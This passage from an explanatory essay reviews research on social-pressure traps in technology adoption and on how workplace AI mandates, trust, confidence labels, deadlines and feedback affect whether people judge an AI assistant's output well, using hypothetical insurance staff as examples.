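The fall from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect, since TikTok is less valuable when fewer friends use it. The last row is the evidence for a trap, because users on average wanted money to leave by themselves but would have paid for everyone to leave. Taken at face value, the TikTok figures imply that being without it while others use it is $79 worse than nobody having it. The figures of $59 and $28 that UNSW and others quote for TikTok come from an earlier draft.

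Users disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for the joint shutdown, but many others were glad that the platforms existed. Among people who did not use TikTok, the share willing to pay for its shutdown was higher, at 83%.

The same experiment was repeated with map apps to test whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. Users still placed a large positive value on the apps when everyone would lose them, so general hostility to technology is an unlikely explanation.

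The experiment is good evidence that such traps exist, but weaker evidence for the exact share of people in them. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who already wanted a break may have been more willing. Students thought the joint Instagram shutdown had about a 45% chance of happening, though those who thought it more likely valued the platforms even more negatively. A plain survey question also gave a different result for TikTok, with only 33% of its users saying they would prefer a world without it.

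### Is AI a collective trap?

Some of the same researchers have looked for a similar pattern in AI for schoolwork. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) describes two main experiments with 1,992 parents of teenagers. In the first, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay to give their child a three-month premium AI subscription, which normally costs $60. They answered separately for cases in which 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. As in the social media study, their answers could have real financial consequences.

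Parents offered about $1.83 more for every 10-percentage-point increase in other teenagers' use of AI. As that use rose from 20% to 80%, their offers rose by about $11, or more than 60%. A follow-up experiment found no sign that parents took wider use as evidence that AI was better, so social pressure is a more likely explanation than learning from others.

The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which students with access to an AI model later did nearly 20% worse at quantitative reasoning without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but offered about as much for the subscription as the others did. They were, however, more likely to prefer a world where no students were allowed to use AI (57%, compared with 44% of parents who had read only about its benefits).

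The parents' beliefs changed without a corresponding change in their individual behaviour. Ruth is in a similar position, since she can learn that an assistant works badly and still have reason to use it. But the parents were judging how AI would affect their children's abilities, not how often its answers were right. Better information about accuracy might affect purchases more.

The evidence for a trap is also less complete than in the social media study. Parents stated their preference for a world without student AI in a survey question, with no money at stake. Their offers were for a premium subscription, so they are weak evidence of how much a child would lose by using no AI at all. Parents may also have offered more at higher rates of use partly because seeing four scenarios in a row made them think their answers should differ.

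Fear of falling behind was not the main reason parents gave. Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works, reports that 20% of parents who supported a ban but let their own child use AI mentioned this fear. More than 70% of parents said AI would help their children in the short run. That help contributes to a trap only if it is an advantage over classmates, which would vanish if they all had the same help. Real assistance with a difficult subject would still be useful if every classmate had it too.

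The study, since published in PNAS according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), therefore suggests that some parents are caught in a trap, but it can't establish how many. It is even weaker evidence about adults at work, where employers can impose AI directly. Since half of employed Americans still hardly use AI, most workplaces are probably some way from the point where other people's use alone makes refusal unbearable.

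### What competition can do for someone who wants no AI

Competition between assistants can help people who object to a particular product. If Ruth's employer moved to a rival that read policy exclusions correctly, her objection would disappear. Sam can move his depreciation tables to an assistant that handles them better. Lower switching costs and better information about errors make competition more effective for both of them. A public model would too, if it gave them another product to choose from.

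Competition between assistants does much less for someone who objects to AI as such, and it may make their position harder. Suppose Sam and the other adjusters each lose 10 a month by using an assistant, and competition halves that loss. They are all better off, at −5 instead of −10. But an adjuster who gives up AI is still at −25, so the penalty for leaving rises from 15 to 20. If the smaller loss also attracts people who had held out, the remaining holdouts may lose still more work.

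Companies can gain by making life worse for people who don't use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones showing messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which may increase iPhone sales by making it embarrassing not to have one. A company selling assistants could similarly advertise that people without AI will fall behind. If employers believed this claim, it would become truer, and rival companies would benefit as much as the one that paid for the advertisement.

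People can escape a trap only if enough of them leave together, which is hard to arrange even with a law. *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a summary of research on Australia's social media ban from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, reports that only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied, whereas about two-thirds would have had to do so before young teenagers thought complying was worthwhile. Schools may be able to coordinate this more easily than countries, because they can set the same rules for a whole class and assess work in the classroom. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that schools could instead adopt structured AI tools together, which would relieve parents of the pressure to buy unrestricted ones but would not satisfy a family that wanted no AI.

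Joan, who wants a person to decide her claim, would gain nothing if her insurer offered ten AI assistants to choose from. Competition between insurers might help her if one promised that a person would read and decide every claim. But she would have to find that insurer before her kitchen flooded, and enough other customers would have to pay for the promise for the insurer to keep offering it.

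## Whether pressure to use AI makes people judge it worse

Ruth has to judge the output of the AI assistant her employer gives her, however many insurers or assistants compete. The case for calibration under pressure assumes that she can, on the grounds that a bonus changes what she does but not how well she judges.

Pressure could change how often users follow the assistant, or how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A direct test would require some people to use an assistant, let others decline it, and compare how well both groups judged its output. No such experiment on a present-day assistant seems to have been published by December 2026. The closest is a 2019 field experiment on a simpler algorithm. The other evidence is mostly indirect, because it comes from people who used AI without being required to or from surveys that cannot separate cause from effect.

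### Compulsory use in a sales office

In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao, Hu and colleagues report an experiment at a Chinese online education company. Sales staff booking trial lessons for prospective students could pick a teacher from a list or let an algorithm choose one. According to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, staff used the algorithm for only about 20% of prospects, mostly those least likely to buy.

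For three weeks, the company required 59 of its 171 sales workers to use the algorithm for every booking and 53 to pick every teacher by hand, and let the other 59 choose. Over the following month, having been required to use the algorithm raised those workers' use of it by 15.8 percentage points, from a starting level of about 21%. They also began to use it more for promising prospects.

Cao and colleagues attribute this to learning rather than habit. The workers whose sales improved most during the compulsory weeks also increased their use of the algorithm most afterwards, while some workers used it less than before. Workers with a free choice showed no such learning, as their use of the algorithm did not depend on how well its earlier bookings had sold.

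One of the researchers, Jiankun Sun, offers an explanation in Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*. Staff who distrusted the algorithm gave it their least promising prospects, so it appeared to perform badly, which confirmed their distrust. Requiring them to use it ended this cycle by showing them how it performed on every kind of prospect.

This is good evidence that a short mandate can reduce undertrust. The algorithm sold about as well as the staff and saved them effort, so using it more was sensible. It is less clear that the workers learned this from good evidence. The share of bookings that led to a purchase rose by about 1.6 percentage points among the compelled workers, but by almost as much among those who were not compelled, so the algorithm cannot explain most of the improvement. The compelled workers made an average of only about 70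 bookings each during the three weeks, so luck could easily have moved one person's results by more than 1.6 points. Some of them may have credited the algorithm with gains it did not cause.

The experiment also measured workers' use of the algorithm, not how well they judged its individual matches. Workers required to use the algorithm saw no list of teachers and could not overrule it, so the experiment did not test whether they could spot a bad match. Unlike them, Ruth can overrule her assistant, and her mandate has no end date.

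### How trust shifts reliance without compulsion

If pressure changed how much people trusted an assistant, it would probably change how much they relied on it too. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each participant 30 problems. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

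In one study, 20 doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. The simulated assistant was right about 71% of the time, while doctors in these studies were right 74% of the time on their own. When a doctor and the assistant disagreed at first, trust made a large difference.

- Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, and 8% when it was lower.
- They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40% otherwise.

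These are correlations, since nobody assigned doctors a level of trust. A doctor who knew little about the diseases might have both trusted the assistant more and missed more of its errors. But the pattern was similar among people without medical training who answered science questions, and the trust ratings came before the decisions they predicted.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant adapt to each person's trust. The table gives the range of results when trust was low or high, across doctors and two groups answering science questions.

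| Trust rating | What the assistant added | Effect on the targeted error | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Reasons for its answer | 13–31% less under-reliance | 10–19% improvement |
| Above 8 | Reasons its answer might be wrong | 10–23% less over-reliance | 8–20% improvement |

Giving reasons all the time worked less well, and always giving the doctors supporting reasons made them less accurate. On the science questions, a compulsory ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance. The adaptive method also worked with a real language model, raising accuracy at moments of low or high trust from 58.4% to 67.8%.

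The method depends on people reporting their trust honestly. Attempts to infer trust from behaviour were only moderately successful. If Ruth's manager could see her ratings, she would have an incentive to exaggerate her trust. The assistant would then keep giving her reasons to doubt it, even on car claims, where she has good reason to accept most of its recommendations.

People can judge AI output badly even when no one pressures them to use it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions where a model had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's top two answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when that suggestion was right and 61% when it was wrong.

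How often people follow advice is also easier to change than how well they choose when to follow it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. For each extra percentage point of right advice that people followed, they also followed 0.88 points more of the wrong advice. Their accuracy would still rise by about half a point, because right advice was three times as common. With an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the same trade would lower accuracy. A mandate could similarly improve an office's results without staff getting better at judging when to follow the assistant, so better results are weak evidence that they have become calibrated.

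### When the assistant states its confidence

A confidence label takes almost no time to read, so it appeals to someone too busy for a proper check. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested such labels in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on half the puzzles.

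Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence. When the labels were reversed, it raised accuracy by only 2 points. People tended to accept wrong advice labelled high confidence and reject right advice labelled low confidence.

Participants also rated advice as slightly more useful when its confidence label matched its correctness (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The level of confidence on the label mattered more, with high-confidence advice scoring 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. A vendor that judged its product by user ratings would therefore have a reason to make it sound confident.

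The size of the effect is uncertain. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle had only one label, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. The scripted labels were also more sharply right or wrong than a real assistant's would be.

Labels could help Ruth decide which 10 of her 40 water files to read. The assistant is wrong on 17 of the 40, so 10 files chosen at random would contain about four errors. If the assistant marked 10 files as doubtful and was wrong on eight, she would catch eight errors in the same time. If it was wrong on only two, she would catch fewer errors than by choosing at random. Time pressure therefore makes accurate labels more valuable and misleading ones more harmful.

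### Quotas, deadlines and the cost of checking

In the decision model, a deadline can stop a user checking by making her time more valuable, even if her beliefs stay the same. People do seem to weigh effort in roughly this way. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research that attributes over-reliance to people weighing effort against benefit. They engaged with an AI's explanations selectively, depending on how hard the task seemed and what they stood to gain. This fits the model's assumption that people check less when checking is more of a burden, but it doesn't show how much less they would check in an office with quotas.

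Direct evidence on time pressure is more mixed. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images with an AI's help. In 7% of cases, the experts replaced a correct first estimate with the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. An error rate that counts mistakes without measuring their size could miss this kind of harm. The study was small, and a time limit in an experiment is milder pressure than a monthly target.

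Surveys of office workers link pressure to use AI with careless use, but cannot show that the pressure causes it. *Workslop* is named after AI-generated work that looks finished but is too poor to be useful. In its survey of 962 American full-time desk workers, 52.7% said they had sent such work to colleagues. This was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little control over their use of it, or worked for organisations that encouraged it. Encouragement may have made people careless, but people whose employers encourage AI probably also send more AI-generated work overall, which gives them more chances to send bad work.

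Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) report in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* that workers who admitted sending workslop mostly blamed being overstretched. The researchers argue that vague mandates on top of heavy workloads lead people to use AI just to be seen using it. People who felt competent and in control of the tools were half as likely to produce workslop. Two of the three researchers work for BetterUp, a coaching company that stands to gain if employers see this as a management problem. Their data may also overlap with those in *Workslop*.

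Employers may also set targets too high because people overestimate how much time AI saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found this mistake on simple tasks, where using AI made people worse at estimating time. If Ruth's company believed that the assistant saved 20 minutes a file when it saved 10, the company might raise her target so much that she lost the time she needed for checking. Asking staff how much time they saved might not reveal the mistake.

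Designers can force people to slow down, as the ten-second pause did. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and people's skills, reports that such friction has reduced over-reliance but users liked it less. Ruth would also have a financial reason to dislike it. A pause on each of 100 claims would take about 17 minutes, and unless her employer lowered the target, she would have to make up the time by reading less.

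### When people stop evaluating what they cannot change

Pressure might also make people care less about whether an assistant is any good. In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), Nora Draper and Joseph Turow describe a similar condition, "digital resignation", in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In an earlier American survey by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper (2015), 58% of respondents wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. People who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned.

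This research is about privacy, so it is only an analogy. It suggests that people can give in to a practice without coming to approve of it, and that better information does not necessarily make them resist. If Ruth became resigned to using the assistant, she could still believe that it was bad at water damage, but she would have less reason to keep that belief up to date.

Rationalisation, in which people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done, would do more immediate damage because it would change the belief itself. In a replication study by Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), 39 laboratories asked people to write an essay against their own opinion. Their attitudes ended up closer to the essay's position than those of people who wrote about something neutral. Emphasising that people were free to refuse made no significant difference to their attitudes.

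If this carries over to AI at work, Ruth is most at risk when she has to defend the assistant's decisions, for example by writing to customers to justify its refusals. Knowing that she does it for the money might not protect her. But writing an essay is very different from using a tool for months, and seeing the tool fail over that time could correct her opinion.

Research on compulsory workplace software offers some support for such a correction. Viswanath Venkatesh and Fred Davis (2000) followed 156 employees at four organisations introducing new systems, which were compulsory at two and optional at the other two. Employees found a system more useful if they believed that people important to them wanted them to use it. This influence weakened over the following months as they gained experience. However, that software mostly carried out users' commands, and its faults were probably easier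 to notice than an AI assistant's plausible but wrong reading of an insurance policy.

An employer can also influence beliefs just by supplying a tool. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) studied a company's AI tool for human resources questions. Some employees seemed to find it credible because it was an internal system, yet one participant described telling users, "You can use AI, but the risk is on you." An employer's choice is some evidence that a tool works if the employer has tested it, but much weaker evidence if the employer chose it for its price and expects staff to answer for its mistakes.

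Many of these employees still judged the tool for themselves by checking its answers, comparing them with other sources, or going back to asking someone when they were unsure. But they could do this because the company had kept those other sources and people available.

### Appearing to use a tool

Some workers respond to pressure by appearing to use a tool while avoiding it. Workers at the Chinese medical-device company padded their queries, and Futurism relays a *Financial Times* report that Amazon staff ran personal tasks through an AI agent to raise their usage figures. This can leave workers' opinions of the tool untested, because sending it pointless questions doesn't show them whether it could help with real ones.

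*The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026) also reports that sales staff at the medical-device company who sent more queries overall tended to sell less, while those who sent more work-related queries tended to sell more. The second pattern could arise because work-related queries gave staff useful practice, or because better salespeople asked better questions.

Other workers hide their AI use. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% had passed off its output as their own. Employers can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much workers rely on AI. They may also be unable to correct mistakes in AI-generated work that they believe a person wrote.

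In *The partial adoption trap*, Ercole (2026) models a related problem in hospitals. Some AI tools help a single doctor straight away but bring large benefits to the hospital only if many doctors reorganise their work around them. For example, software that transcribes consultations can help a doctor finish notes sooner, but waiting lists will shrink only if enough doctors, and the booking system, change how they schedule patients.

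Each doctor in the model rejects the tool, adopts it partially for private convenience, or adopts it fully and reorganises. Doctors tend to copy colleagues who are doing better. Let *x* be the share of doctors who adopt fully while the rest adopt partially, and let *B*(*x*) be the benefit that reorganisation then creates. Each full adopter receives a fraction *a* of it. Compared with partial adoption, full adoption costs a doctor *c* more in disruption and gives up private convenience worth *b*. The tipping point is the value of *x* at which

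*aB*(*x*) = *c* + *b*.

Below the tipping point, doctors drift towards partial adoption until everyone is doing it, and above it they drift towards full adoption. Suppose *c* is 10, *b* is 5 and doctors expect to receive 30% of the benefit. Full adoption is then worthwhile only once the benefit reaches 50. If that happens when half the doctors have reorganised, a hospital that persuades only a third of them will slip back to partial adoption. If the benefit can never exceed 100 and doctors expect to receive 15% of it or less, there is no tipping point, and the gains from even a successful campaign will not last.

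In the model, every doctor uses the tool in both outcomes, so employers who measure adoption by counting users cannot distinguish between them. Ercole also argues that individual incentives alone will not solve the problem if doctors expect the hospital to keep the gains, and recommends setting the doctors' share by contract and introducing the tool to whole teams.

Partial adopters in this model actually use the tool, unlike workers who send junk queries. The model also leaves out errors and assumes that full adoption would be beneficial. A doctor who used the software only for note-taking because it was unreliable at everything else would be well calibrated, but the model would count them as a partial adopter. It is plausible to extend the model to workers who comply only for show, since those who expect no share of the gains have little reason to do more than the mandate requires, but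 this is theory that has not yet been tested against data.

### When required use can improve judgement

The sales experiment shows that people may need a push to find out what an algorithm can do. Required use also gives them practice. Ruth learned about the water claims because her job required her to see hundreds of recommendations, and a colleague who had refused the assistant from the start would know less about where it fails.

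But using AI does not reliably teach people to judge it. *When AI performs, what remains?* cites a study in which trust in AI agents rose more after use among less skilled workers than among skilled ones. The review suggests that trust may grow fastest where it is least well calibrated, though no one has tested this. It also describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved drafting more for junior lawyers than for senior ones, but the juniors were no better on average when they later worked without it.

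Long use could also weaken the skills that checking requires. The same review reports that doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If routine use was the cause, a mandate could make people worse at catching errors while giving them more practice with the tool.

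Whether practice helps depends largely on the feedback that comes with it. The evidence suggests several conditions.

- **It should be prompt and concern particular outputs.** Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned the right answer after every problem, and they concede that most real settings offer nothing like this. Ruth may hear about a wrongful refusal months later, if at all.
- **It should cover accepted and rejected outputs on every kind of task.** Customers appeal against wrongful refusals and keep quiet about wrongful payments. If the assistant made 10 errors of each kind and half the wrongly refused customers appealed, Ruth would hear of five errors, all in the same direction, and might conclude that it was simply too strict.
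- **It should include a comparison.** The compelled sales staff saw their results improve, but could not see that their colleagues' results had improved as much. Ruth would need to know how often handlers make mistakes without the assistant.
- **It should cover enough cases.** Three errors in 10 water files would be strong evidence that the assistant was not 95% accurate on them, since an assistant that good would make so many only about 1% of the time. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% on cars, Ruth would have to read about 150 files.

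People also need to be free to act on what they learn. In research reported by the trade publication HR Dive, making workers wait for the power to override an AI appeared to reduce their motivation, which could limit learning. Cao warns that staff who feel pressured without understanding why may become more resistant.

An employer could combine these conditions in a short trial by requiring everyone to use the assistant for three weeks, having someone read a random sample of files in full, showing staff the errors by type of claim, and then letting them decide how to use it. Ruth currently gets plenty of practice with the assistant but almost no feedback.
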